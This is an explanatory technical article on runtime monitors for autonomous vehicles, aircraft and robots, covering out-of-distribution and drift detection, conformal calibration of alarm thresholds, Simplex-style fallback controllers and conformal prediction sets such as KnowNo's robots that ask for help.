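# Concept Drift Detection and Conformal Prediction as Triggers for Safe Fallback in Autonomous Systems

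## What counts as an unseen situation, and what does it mean to degrade safely?

Autonomous vehicles, aircraft and robots increasingly rely on learned models, programs that get their behaviour from training examples instead of hand-written rules. Such a model usually works well on data that resemble its training data but may fail badly on data that do not. Engineers use two families of statistical methods, conformal prediction and drift detection, to try to detect unfamiliar data while the machine is running. Conformal prediction scores how strange a new observation looks and ranks that score among the scores of held-out examples. Drift detection looks for a lasting change in a stream of observations. An alarm from either can trigger a fallback, a safer and usually less capable way of operating, such as slowing down or stopping.

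*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) gives a simple example, a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to steer while taxiing. From each image, a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline and its heading relative to the runway, and a conventional controller uses both estimates to steer. The network was trained on images of clear mornings. In the simulation, rain begins after 20 seconds of clear weather. The estimates immediately become wrong, and the aircraft rolls off the runway in all 20 runs.

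### What changes when it rains

Each rainy image is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning a single input unlike the model's training data. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, point out that the field has no agreed definition of the term. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a standard set of small photographs in steps. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. It is hard to say at which step the pictures became OOD, because the classifier still got four in five right after the first. Guérin and colleagues argue that, strictly speaking, only the training images are in distribution beyond doubt.

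Drift is a lasting change in the distribution that the data come from. A single rain shower is not drift, but moving the aircraft to a much rainier airport causes it. In a covariate shift, only the inputs change, and the right answer for a given input stays the same. Rain causes this kind of shift because it changes how the runway looks but not where it is, so a good enough observer could still work out the aircraft's position from the image. In a concept shift, the relation between inputs and right answers changes. For example, if a knock turns the camera two degrees on its mount, the images look as ordinary as before, but each one now corresponds to a different heading.

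A monitor that examines only the images is unlikely to detect the turned camera. Sinha and colleagues note in their 2022 overview that methods for flagging strange inputs generally apply only to covariate shift. Their example of the harder case is a delivery drone whose motors slowly wear out, making a learned model of how the drone responds to commands dangerously inaccurate. To detect such a change, the operator needs an independent measure of the truth, such as a GPS position to compare with the camera's estimate.

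Drift often has ordinary causes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists blurred cameras, loosening sensor mounts, software that expects Celsius but receives Fahrenheit, and cars built for American roads but used in Britain.

### How to judge an alarm

The runtime monitor watches the system in operation and raises the alarm. We can count the monitor's errors only after defining what it should catch. In the taxiing study, Sinha and colleagues set a bound on the error in the network's estimate and call any larger error a perception fault. The designer chooses this bound. A loose bound makes the aircraft drive cautiously all the time, because the controller has to allow for larger errors, while a tight one sends it into fallback even when errors are small.

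Three quantities describe the monitor. The false alarm rate is the share of nominal cases (those in which the learned component can be trusted) that trigger an alarm, such as one that stops the aircraft on a clear morning. The miss rate is the share of dangerous cases in which no alarm comes in time. An alarm that sounds after the aircraft has run onto the grass counts as a miss. Detection delay is the time, or the number of observations, between the change and the alarm.

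An error rate is hard to interpret without its unit. Even one false alarm per thousand images, at one image per second, means a needless stop about every 17 minutes of taxiing. False alarm and miss rates are also hard to interpret separately, because a monitor that constantly raises an alarm has a miss rate of zero.

### Two decisions on two timescales

When the rain starts, the aircraft has a second or two to decide whether it can keep steering by camera. This decision happens within an episode, which is one complete run of a task, in this case one taxi to the end of the runway. It concerns the current input, and the possible responses are immediate: slowing down, stopping, or handing control to something else.

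Another decision depends on evidence gathered over weeks. In *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) describe a fleet of autonomous aircraft that repeatedly use the same runways while their sensors age and the light changes. Each run may look passable on its own, so the operator has to check whether the runs as a group still resemble those the engineers used to build the system. A single odd observation isn't enough to show a shift, because it may be a rare event in unchanged conditions. Luo and colleagues state that their detector is meant to inform decisions about the next deployments, not to stop a run that has hit something sudden. The operator may keep the aircraft out of the rain, recalibrate the monitor, retrain the network or ground the fleet.

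Waiting until performance drops can mean detecting a fault too late. Luo and colleagues give the example of a bolt that slowly works loose. It does its job until it falls out, so a record of successful runs gives no warning. Well-engineered systems make this worse in a way, because other components compensate for a weakening one and hide the problem until they no longer can.

The two decisions tolerate different errors. A false alarm within an episode delays one aircraft by a few minutes, so a monitor that raises false alarms fairly often may be acceptable. A false alarm about the whole fleet is far more disruptive, but evidence can accumulate over many runs before anyone acts. Detection delay is measured in episodes for the fleet, compared with seconds within an episode.

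They also depend on each other. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a shift in the data may invalidate the calibration behind a runtime threshold even if the system remains safe for now. If the engineers set the taxiing monitor's threshold on summer images, its false alarm rate in January is unknown, even if the aircraft keeps to the centreline all winter. A detector that works across episodes can therefore serve as a check on the monitor that works within them.

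Using one tool for both jobs is also risky because a drift test that treats consecutive frames as independent evidence could report a change during a normal trip. The images in a single run closely resemble each other, and a vehicle usually meets one kind of weather per trip, while its training set mixes many trips and many kinds of weather. Even a normal trip therefore differs from the training data as a whole, as Sinha and colleagues note in the 2022 overview.

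### Unusual inputs and unsafe ones

Much of the research on monitors focuses on detecting whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD), but an operator wants to know whether the model's answer is wrong. A model may work well in rain even if its training data included none, and it may fail on a clear morning similar to those it was trained on.

Guérin and colleagues measured the gap by simulating a perfect OOD detector, which they could do because they knew where every test image came from. They ran it on 27 collections of OOD images with two networks each. It did best on images of objects outside the network's categories, but even there it caught fewer than 93% of the network's errors in the median experiment. The errors it missed were on ordinary images. On blurred, brightened or pixelated images, the detector did worse and also rejected many correct answers. These benchmarks use small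 photographs, so the percentages do not carry over to runways, but a perfect OOD detector will miss some errors of any network that makes mistakes on familiar data.

Aviation has figures of its own. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a network to find the runway in images of a landing approach and attached different monitors to it. One computes four simple properties of the image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejects the image if any of them lies outside the usual range of the training set. Another looks inside the network and rejects a detection whose internal values fall outside the range typical of correct detections. Dario and colleagues report shares of all images. Converted into error rates per image, with a miss meaning that the monitor let a wrong answer pass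 and a false alarm that it rejected a right one, the results are these:

| Test images | Monitor | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Image properties | 80% | 19% |
| Unaltered | Network internals | 80% | 8% |
| Heavy artificial fog | Image properties | 4% | 94% |
| Heavy artificial fog | Network internals | 73% | 13% |

In fog, the image-property monitor catches almost every error because it rejects almost every image, although the network still finds the runway correctly in 71% of them. The monitor works as an OOD detector, since the images are foggy, but it is close to useless for identifying when the network fails, in fog or in clear weather. The high miss rate is partly due to strict scoring, which counts a slightly misplaced runway outline as an error. Even so, all the monitors together, including a third monitor that checks the aircraft's position against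 fixed limits, caught only about half of the errors on the unaltered images and rejected 39% of the correct answers. Dario and colleagues conclude that such a system would be unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

Errors on normal-looking images are harder to explain. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes one way they may arise. An image can look valid and produce a confident estimate even when the internal network features that the estimate normally depends on are missing. The paper proposes checking for those features and discarding the estimate if they are absent.

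A wrong answer does not always cause an accident. Sinha and colleagues contrast a drone that fails to detect a distant bird with one that fails to detect a nearby tree. For the taxiing aircraft, an error of one metre hardly matters on the centreline but matters a great deal at the runway's edge. A monitor that ignores where the vehicle is and what it is about to do will treat harmless and dangerous errors alike.

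### The declared limits of operation

Designers also specify in advance the conditions in which they intend a system to operate safely, such as weather, roads or runways, and time of day. This set of conditions is called the operational design domain (ODD). The concept comes from road vehicles, where SAE International's standard J3016 defines it for a whole driving system. According to Dario and colleagues, the European aviation regulator EASA has adapted it to individual machine-learning components within a larger system.

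An ODD is a written specification, and it seldom matches the training distribution, which is whatever the training images contain. Dario and colleagues wrote an ODD for their landing task that required clear daylight and a position within a defined approach cone. Only 64% of the 12,212 training images in the public dataset they used lay inside that cone. They could not check the weather because the dataset does not record it.

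Mismatches in the other direction are more dangerous. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. Chinese signs are outside its ODD, but the ODD does include a rare European sign that the model may never have learned because it had only a handful of training images.

The right safeguard therefore depends on whether the aircraft's designers included rain in the ODD. If the ODD excludes rain, the aircraft may no longer taxi by camera once rain starts, however good its estimates are, and a rain sensor with a simple rule can enforce this. If the ODD allows rain but the training images contain none, that rule doesn't apply, and a statistical monitor is useful.

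### Handing over control

The standard design for acting on an alarm is older than deep learning. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) sums it up as "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrates it with two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. The system runs the fast program and checks that its output is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, the system falls back on the slow program, so the result is always correct and usually fast.

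For moving machines, the same idea is called the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts as a high-performance controller without any guarantee of safety, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a safety monitor that chooses between them. A steering command can't be checked for correctness the way a sorted list can, so in Sha's version the monitor checks whether the resulting state would stay within the simple controller's stability margin, the region in which that controller can still keep the machine stable. If not, it rejects the command. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one derived from the 747's control laws, by then in use for over 25 years. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the envelope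 that the secondary one can handle.

Designs differ in how the fallback intervenes and whether it later returns control. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) emphasises that in Simplex the backup takes over all at once. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the backup in traditional Simplex then keeps control permanently, whereas their variant can return control to the capable controller. Nesti and colleagues also allow a return, but warn that switching back and forth between two controllers can destabilise the machine. One remedy is to set a stricter condition for switching back than for switching away. Zheng and colleagues describe a milder intervention, shielding, which blocks or alters a single dangerous action and leaves the capable controller in charge.

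Simplex has a weakness when the component in doubt is the perception system. The switching rule depends on the machine's state, and the taxiing aircraft gets its position from the same network whose accuracy the rain has reduced. If the network places the aircraft on the centreline while it is drifting towards the grass, the rule does not switch to the simple controller. Nesti and colleagues tested their design on a pendulum and a small rover, using monitors that check physical quantities such as speed and distance to obstacles, and left OOD detection to future work. Camera-based control also needs a check on whether the state estimate is reliable, and a simple controller that works without that estimate. Sinha and colleagues therefore restrict the fallback in their taxiing study to measurements that stay accurate when the camera fails.

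### From slowing down to stopping

A fallback can have more than one level. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies Simplex to a taxiing aircraft whose network was trained only on afternoon images. The monitor can slow or stop the aircraft, depending on its predicted distance from the centreline, and one stated aim is to stop as rarely as possible.

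*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) describes a fallback that slows a taxiing aircraft in steps, one for each detected failure. If a safe image arrives, the normal controller resumes; if failures continue, the aircraft may come to a complete stop. Slowing down helps because the aircraft covers less ground on each bad estimate. With the fallback, the share of situations that end in failure fell from 25.75% to 14.83%, so more than half of the failures remained. Some of these show that a monitor can also encounter unseen situations. One test runway had yellow lines that confused the steering network, and the failure detector predicted those failures poorly because its own training data contained no runway with yellow lines. A second fallback in the paper keeps the aircraft moving by replacing the camera's estimate with a noisy GPS position.

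In road-vehicle standards, the final fallback is called the minimal risk condition. It is the stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot or should not continue its trip. "Minimal" is relative, since a car stopped on the hard shoulder is safer than one stopped in a live traffic lane.

Some machines also cannot safely stop where they are. Zheng and colleagues give emergency braking for a car and hovering for a drone as examples of trusted behaviour, but a drone that has lost its camera cannot hover forever, and if it lands at once it may come down on a busy road. Sinha and colleagues therefore define a recovery set, the states in which the machine can remain safe without the failed component. They make the drone plan its normal flight so that it can always reach one of these states, because it may be too late to look for one after the alarm sounds.

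## How does conformal calibration turn an anomaly score into an alarm?

Most anomaly detectors produce a nonconformity score, a number that is larger the stranger an input looks. To turn that score into an alarm that triggers a fallback, someone must choose the threshold above which the aircraft should stop steering by camera. Engineers often choose it by intuition or by looking at plots. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) point out in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that engineers who do this cannot tell how often the detector will flag normal observations by mistake. Conformal calibration sets the threshold using the scores of held-out nominal examples, which puts a known upper limit on the false alarm rate.

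### Choosing a score and a threshold

Almost any measure of how unusual an input is can serve as the score. A common choice is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuild the image from them. It rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the difference between the original and the copy indicates how unfamiliar the image is. Another option is the average distance from the new input to its nearest neighbours in the training data. Engineers can also train several networks on the same task and measure how much their outputs differ. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager, 2024) applies this method to a car's predictions of where pedestrians will walk.

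Calibration then takes four steps:

1. Fit the score on the training data and freeze it.
2. Compute the score of n nominal cases that played no part in the training. These cases are the calibration set.
3. Choose a target false alarm rate α, sort the n scores, and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. In operation, raise an alarm whenever a new score exceeds the threshold.

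With 99 calibration cases and a target of 5%, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95. The threshold is the 95th smallest score, and four calibration cases lie above it.

A strict target needs a large calibration set. If the set is too small, k exceeds n, no score in the list is high enough to serve as the threshold, and the monitor never raises an alarm. This happened in *ConfGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor for language-model agents that plan engine maintenance. The experiment had 50 calibration engines, but a 1% target requires at least 99.

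### Why the false alarm rate stays below the target

The proof needs one assumption, exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new nominal case are equally likely to come in any order. If this holds and no two scores are equal, then when the new score is sorted together with the 99 calibration scores, it is equally likely to land in each of the 100 positions. It triggers an alarm only if it exceeds the 95th smallest calibration score, which puts it in one of the positions 96 to 100, so the probability of a false alarm is 5 in 100.

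For any n and α, n + 1 − k of the n + 1 possible positions trigger an alarm. Since k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α), the probability of a false alarm is at most α. Ties can only lower this probability, because an alarm requires a score strictly above the threshold. Without ties, rounding k up leaves the probability less than 1/(n + 1) below α. The argument does not depend on how the scores are distributed or what kind of network produced them.

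The conformal p-value expresses the same comparison as a fraction:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new one) / (n + 1)

If two of the 99 calibration scores are at least as large as the new one, p is 3/100. A small p means the input is unusual, and raising an alarm when p is at most α gives the rule above.

The added 1 counts the new case itself. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) leaves it out, which hardly matters with 2,040 calibration images. It would matter with 50 images and a target of 1%, because the uncorrected fraction drops below 1% whenever the new score exceeds all 50 others. A nominal case has a 1 in 51 chance of doing so, almost twice the target rate.

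### The rate for one particular monitor

The 5% bound is an average over the randomness in both the new case and the 99 cases that the engineers happened to collect. A manufacturer usually calibrates once and then uses that threshold for months. If the 99 cases had unusually low anomaly scores, the threshold is too low for as long as it stays in use.

The size of this effect follows from a standard result about sorted random numbers. For each calibration score, some share of all nominal cases scores lower. If the cases are independent and the scores vary continuously, these shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the k-th smallest of n shares follows the distribution Beta(k, n + 1 − k). This k-th smallest share is the conditional coverage, the share of nominal cases that the monitor lets pass given its particular calibration set. The false alarm rate is one minus the coverage.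 For 99 cases and a 5% target, it follows Beta(5, 95), with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. Contreras and colleagues print the two parameters of the coverage distribution in reverse order, which would mean that only about 5% of nominal cases pass in this example.

So a monitor with a correct 5% guarantee has a 44% chance of an actual false alarm rate above 5%, and roughly one such monitor in ten has a rate above 8%. With 999 calibration cases, the standard deviation of this rate falls to 0.7 percentage points. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) tested the theory by calibrating the same score on 53 separate sets of 10,000 house-number photographs. The resulting false alarm rates followed the predicted Beta distribution almost exactly.

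Strict false-alarm targets need more calibration data than loose ones. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) note in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the spread of the true false-alarm rate, relative to the target α, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(nα), where n is the number of calibration cases. Even with 1,600 cases, a monitor that aims for 1% may well have a true rate above 1.5%.

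An engineer can raise the threshold to be more certain about one monitor's false-alarm rate. Using the 98th of the 99 scores instead of the 95th cuts the chance that the true rate exceeds 5% from 44% to about 4%. The average false-alarm rate falls to 2%, but more of the dangerous inputs go undetected. Bates and colleagues give corrections that hold for every threshold at once. In their example with 1,000 calibration cases and 90% confidence, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038.

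### When the comparison is unfair

Conformal calibration fails if the new nominal case differs systematically from the calibration cases. Calibrating on training images can cause this, because an autoencoder reconstructs the images it learned from better than new ones. Their scores are therefore too low, and the resulting threshold produces too many false alarms. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) used the same recordings for training and calibration. They report that this worked well in their experiments but acknowledge that their proof requires separate data.

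Frames from a single run are also too similar to count as separate examples, so Contreras and colleagues take one random moment from each recorded trajectory for their calibration set.

Conditions also change after calibration, as when a threshold set on summer images is still used in January. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, lists changes in operator behavior as another cause of such shifts. Any shift that raises the scores of harmless inputs also raises the false alarm rate.

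Faulty cases in the calibration set tend to have the opposite effect. Suppose the target false alarm rate is 2%, but 5% of the supposedly nominal recordings contain an unnoticed fault and these have the highest scores. The threshold then lies among the scores of the faulty cases, and the monitor will let similar faults pass. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that such contamination often pushes the false alarm rate well below its target and makes real outliers harder to detect. An operator who looks only at false alarms would mistake this for good performance.

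### From single frames to whole episodes

The guarantee so far covers one decision, but a monitor makes a new decision at every time step. If each step of a nominal episode has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a 100-step episode has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of at least one false alarm. An aircraft that stopped at every alarm would therefore almost never reach the runway in an episode of that length.

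Real steps are not independent. If all 100 scores rose and fell together, the false-alarm rate per episode would stay at 5%. The actual rate lies between that and the rate for independent steps, and it can't be determined from a per-step calibration. Tightening the per-step target is a clumsy solution because it requires so much calibration data. To get 5% per episode from independent steps, the target would have to be about 0.05% per step, and the monitor would need roughly 1,950 calibration cases before it could raise any alarm.

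A better solution is to treat the whole episode as one case. The engineers record n nominal episodes, note the highest score in each, and apply the same rule to these n maxima. A new episode triggers an alarm exactly when its maximum exceeds the threshold, so the rank argument bounds the false alarm rate per episode. Frames within an episode may depend on each other in any way, because only the episodes need to be exchangeable. Episode length still matters, since a longer episode has more chances to reach a high score. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), the guarantee therefore covers new episodes only up to a fixed maximum length.

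The drawback is that n is now the number of episodes. Römer and colleagues had ten calibration episodes for each of their two real-robot tasks, folding a rope and pushing a chair. Ten episodes cannot support a bound below 1 in 11, or about 9%, but the paper reports results averaged over targets from 10% down to 1%.

### A threshold that changes over time

A constant threshold can miss anomalies if the score normally varies during an episode. Suppose the taxiing monitor's score averages 2 on straight stretches and 5 at junctions, where the camera sees more unfamiliar markings. The threshold has to be high enough, perhaps 8, to avoid frequent false alarms at junctions, so a score of 6 on a straight stretch causes no alarm even though it is highly unusual there.

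A functional conformal band solves this by letting the threshold follow the normal course of the score. Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *The Importance of Being a Band*, developed the method for data that consist of whole curves. Robotics researchers use a one-sided version:

1. Split the nominal calibration episodes into two groups. From the first, compute the mean score μ(t) and a typical spread σ(t) at each time step t.
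2. For each episode in the second group, compute R, the largest value of (score − μ(t)) / σ(t) at any time step.
3. Sort the values of R and take the k-th smallest, q, with k computed as before from the size of the second group.
4. Raise an alarm when the score at time t exceeds μ(t) + qσ(t).

A new episode crosses this threshold at some point if and only if its R exceeds q. Each episode is again reduced to a single number, so the same proof applies. In the taxiing example, suppose the spread is 0.5 on straight stretches and 1 at junctions, and q is 3. The threshold is then 3.5 on straight stretches and 8 at junctions, so the score of 6 on a straight stretch triggers an alarm.

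Some recent work takes shortcuts here. *Foresight* (2026) computes the mean and the values of R from the same episodes. Each calibration episode therefore pulls the mean towards itself, while the new episode does not, so the comparison is slightly unfair. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses the ordinary quantile without the correction for the new case, and describes its error level as approximate for that reason. Neither shortcut would matter much with thousands of episodes. But with ten episodes and a 10% target, using the ordinary quantile doubles the false alarm probability from 9% to 18%, because it sets the threshold at the second-highest value instead of the highest.

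Römer and colleagues compared both per-episode methods with a simpler threshold that also varies over time but treats each step separately. Their monitor tracks two scores, one for unfamiliar images and one for the robot's uncertainty about its next actions, and raises an alarm only when both are too high. Averaged over five tasks, the error rates per episode were as follows, with a miss meaning a failed episode without any alarm:

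| Threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, from episode maxima | 13% | 41% |
| Functional band | 16% | 28% |
| Set separately at each step | 35% | 9% |

The first two false alarm rates exceed the targets of 1% to 10%. This does not contradict the proof, because at least half of the test episodes in every task had conditions that were absent from the calibration episodes, such as different block sizes. The functional band looks like the better of the two methods with a guarantee, since it missed far fewer failures and raised only a few more false alarms. But Römer and colleagues used the per-step threshold for their main results, and it is the only version that their guarantee does not cover. It gave the earliest warnings, and they judged the methods by a measure that rewards early detection.

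### Pooling evidence over a short window

A single odd frame is weak evidence for an alarm. Cai and Koutsoukos found that an alarm based on one p-value would be oversensitive, so they combine several. Their method builds on inductive conformal anomaly detection, where "inductive" means that engineers split the data once and compute the calibration scores in advance. The older version recomputed every score for each new input, which is too slow for a moving car.

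They tested it on a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. A network estimates the distance to the car ahead from camera images, and heavy rain makes its estimates wrong enough to cause a crash. One version of the monitor uses a network that maps ordinary images close to a fixed central point, and the score is the squared distance from that point. For each new frame the monitor computes a p-value and combines it with those of the preceding frames, N in total, into

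M = ∫₀¹ ∏ᵢ ε pᵢ^(ε−1) dε

The product runs over the N p-values in the window, and the integral averages over ε, which controls how strongly small p-values count. M becomes large only if many of the p-values are small. Ten p-values of 0.5 give an M of about 0.2. Changing one of them to 0.01 raises M only to about 0.4, but if all ten are 0.01, M is about 180 million. The natural logarithm of M is then 19, above the alarm threshold of 14 used in one of the tested settings.

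The other version scores reconstruction error and needs no window of frames. It uses a variational autoencoder, which can produce many slightly different copies of an image, and pools the p-values of N copies of the current frame. It then uses a separate running sum to check whether M stays high. Ten copies take about 37 milliseconds to produce and twenty take about 75, while a new frame arrives every 50 milliseconds. The distance-based version needs about 2 milliseconds.

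The conformal guarantee does not carry over to the pooled alarm. A large M would be improbable on nominal data if the p-values were independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, but consecutive frames are alike, and a harmless oddity stays in view for many of them. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that the p-values in their window may not be independent, but argue that frames in a short window differ mainly by random noise, so exchangeability is a fair approximation. That would make the frames exchangeable with each other, but the proof also requires them to be exchangeable with the calibration images. The copies of a single frame have a similar weakness because they share whatever is unusual about it. In one nominal episode, the autoencoder reproduced a speed-limit sign poorly, and the pooled evidence rose until the car passed the sign.

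The p-values also share a calibration set, which makes them dependent even if the frames are independent. Bates and colleagues show that with three times as many new cases as calibration cases, this dependence can raise the error rate of Fisher's method, a classical way of combining p-values, from a nominal 5% to 20.5%. The effect is negligible for ten frames and 2,040 calibration images, but it grows as a monitor pools evidence over a long stream.

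Cai and Koutsoukos instead searched for alarm thresholds that kept the average detection delay under 25 frames. They measured few false alarms in their simulations, but choosing thresholds this way does not guarantee a bound on false alarms.

### A valid threshold on a poor score

Calibration sets the false alarm rate but does not improve the miss rate of a poor score. For example, a monitor that ignores the camera and uses a random number as its score can be validly calibrated to raise a false alarm in 5% of nominal cases. It will also raise an alarm in only 5% of dangerous cases and miss the other 95%. *ConfGuard* states that a weak underlying model reduces its monitor's detection power, but the bound on false alarms still holds.

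Researchers often compare anomaly scores by their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen nominal one. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and a random score has an AUROC of 0.5. *Inductive Conformal Out-of-distribution Detection based on Adversarial Autoencoders* (Cai, Ozdagli and colleagues, 2021) applied one conformal method to several kinds of unfamiliar data. A network trained on handwritten digits separated them from photographed house numbers with an AUROC of 1.0. The AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.94 for inputs from unknown categories and was about 0.68 on a task without images. If nominal and OOD scores were both normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.68 and a false alarm rate of 5% would mean missing about 84% of OOD inputs.

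Published AUROC figures have sampling error. Novello and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks can be too optimistic because they estimate the false alarm rate from a finite set of nominal test images and treat the estimate as exact. Their method replaces the estimate with an upper limit, using the corrections of Bates and colleagues. With a chosen confidence, the true false alarm rate is below this limit at every threshold. They then recompute the AUROC from the corrected rates.

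On OpenOOD, a widely used collection of image benchmarks, the correction at 99% confidence usually lowers results by one or two points out of 100. For example, the result for a nearest-neighbour score falls from 90.7 to 89.7 on one test. Results for two other scores on that test differ by only 0.03 points before correction, so a ranking based on such gaps means little. The reductions vary more and are often larger on ADBench, a second benchmark where many of the test sets are smaller.

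The corrected figure is cautious but not necessarily more accurate, as Novello and colleagues acknowledge, because an uncorrected estimate can also be too low. That caution is reasonable in a safety case, where overstating a detector's performance is worse than understating it. But the correction covers only the nominal images. The detection rate still depends on the benchmark's OOD images, and a runway in the rain may not resemble any of them.

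## Can the prediction set itself give the warning?

The scores so far measure how strange an input looks. Conformal prediction can also score a model's answers to produce a prediction set, which is a group of possible answers built to contain the true one with a chosen probability. These sets often grow on unfamiliar inputs, so their size can serve as a warning, but the method doesn't guarantee that they will grow. A system that relies on set size instead of a separate anomaly score gets no warning when a set stays small and leaves out the true answer.

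The calibration works as before, with prediction errors in place of anomaly scores. Suppose engineers know the true distance from the centreline for 99 held-out runway images, and the network's 95th smallest error on them is 0.8 metres. If the network estimates 1 metre for a new image, the prediction set runs from 0.2 to 1.8 metres. The set's coverage, which is the probability that it contains the true distance, is at least 95%, provided the new image is exchangeable with the other 99.

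A prediction set of this simple kind cannot give a warning, because it is 1.6 metres wide for every image, in sunshine or rain. To make the width vary, engineers divide each error by the model's estimate of its uncertainty, σ, before they calibrate. The set is then the model's prediction plus or minus qσ, where q is the calibrated threshold. Because q is the same for every image, the set widens in the rain only if σ rises, and calibration does not affect whether it does.

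### Keeping clear of the whole region

For a vehicle among pedestrians or other cars, the prediction set is a region that may contain another road user a few seconds from now. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) credits Lindemann and colleagues (2023) with building such regions into model predictive control (MPC). MPC repeatedly plans the next few seconds and carries out only the first step of each plan. With the region built in, the planner must keep a safe distance from every point in it.

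As with anomaly scores, calibrating on the maximum from each episode gives one threshold for the whole episode. Rahaman and colleagues calibrate on the largest scaled prediction error over all time steps, look-ahead times and road users. If the planner finds a permissible plan at every step, the episode stays free of collisions with at least the chosen probability. But large prediction regions may leave no permissible plan, and the vehicle then needs a fallback.

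*Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty* (Li, Girard and Kolmanovsky, 2025) presents a cruise controller that handles this case. Three networks estimate the distance to the car ahead from a pair of camera images, and σ combines their individual uncertainty estimates with the disagreement between them. The controller favours accelerations that would remain safe for a large q, rather than fixing q in advance, and converts the q it achieves into a lower bound on the probability of safety. For example, if 99% of the calibration errors lie within q, the bound is about 98%. The allowance for error doubles from 1% to about 2% because the controller calculates relative speed from two successive distance estimates, and either could be wrong. If no plan is safe even for a set of zero width, the car brakes as hard as it can.

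Li and colleagues trained and calibrated the networks in a driving simulator at noon in clear weather. The sets widened when the car ahead was more than 20 metres away and took up about one pixel of the image. They also widened in heavy rain and at night, which the training data did not include. However, the paper shows this only in example plots and gives no coverage or collision rates for these conditions, so the sets may still have been too narrow. The safety bound is also doubtful in these conditions because it depends on errors measured at noon. Even at noon, the conformal guarantee applies only to a q fixed in advance, but this controller chooses a new q for each image.

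### Asking for help when several answers remain

When a robot chooses between a few actions, the prediction set is a short list. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, the best-known system of this kind, for robots that follow spoken or written instructions. In one example, someone asks a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter. A language model writes four candidate actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each of the five.

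KnowNo scores each calibration example as 1 minus the probability of the correct option. It then keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot shows the list to a person, who picks the correct option or stops the robot if it is not listed. For tasks with several steps, the score comes from the step where the correct option had the lowest probability, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

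Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 scenarios. Because a calibration set can be unrepresentative by chance, they had to calibrate for an error rate of about 11% to be 99% confident that the actual rate would be below 15%. In the kitchen, 87% of the plans were correct, against a target of 85%, but the robot asked for help in 67% of trials. Without help, 62% of the plans were correct. In a multi-step food-sorting task, 76% of the plans were correct, against a target of 75%, and the robot asked for help at least once in 92% of trials.

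These help rates are high partly because the researchers deliberately made the instructions ambiguous. The guarantee assumes that the person answers correctly and that the text given to the language model describes the objects correctly. It covers the plan but not its execution, and only 76% of the kitchen tasks succeeded.

KnowNo also shows that set size can respond to a model's weakness if the weakness is present during calibration. Ren and colleagues replaced the original language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options on the list. Recalibration produced a threshold that allowed for this bias, so 87% of the plans were still correct, but the help rate rose to 86%. A weakness that appears only after calibration does not affect the threshold.

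Much of the later work tries to reduce how often the robot asks for help. *Introspective Planning*, by Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), gives the language model examples of reasoning about ambiguous instructions, so that its uncertainty better matches the ambiguity of the task. *CoFineLLM*, by Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), trains a small language model with a penalty for prediction sets that contain a wrong action alongside the right one. In a simulated grid world with a 95% target, the robot asked for help at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary training. Both versions produced a correct plan in 98.7% of missions.

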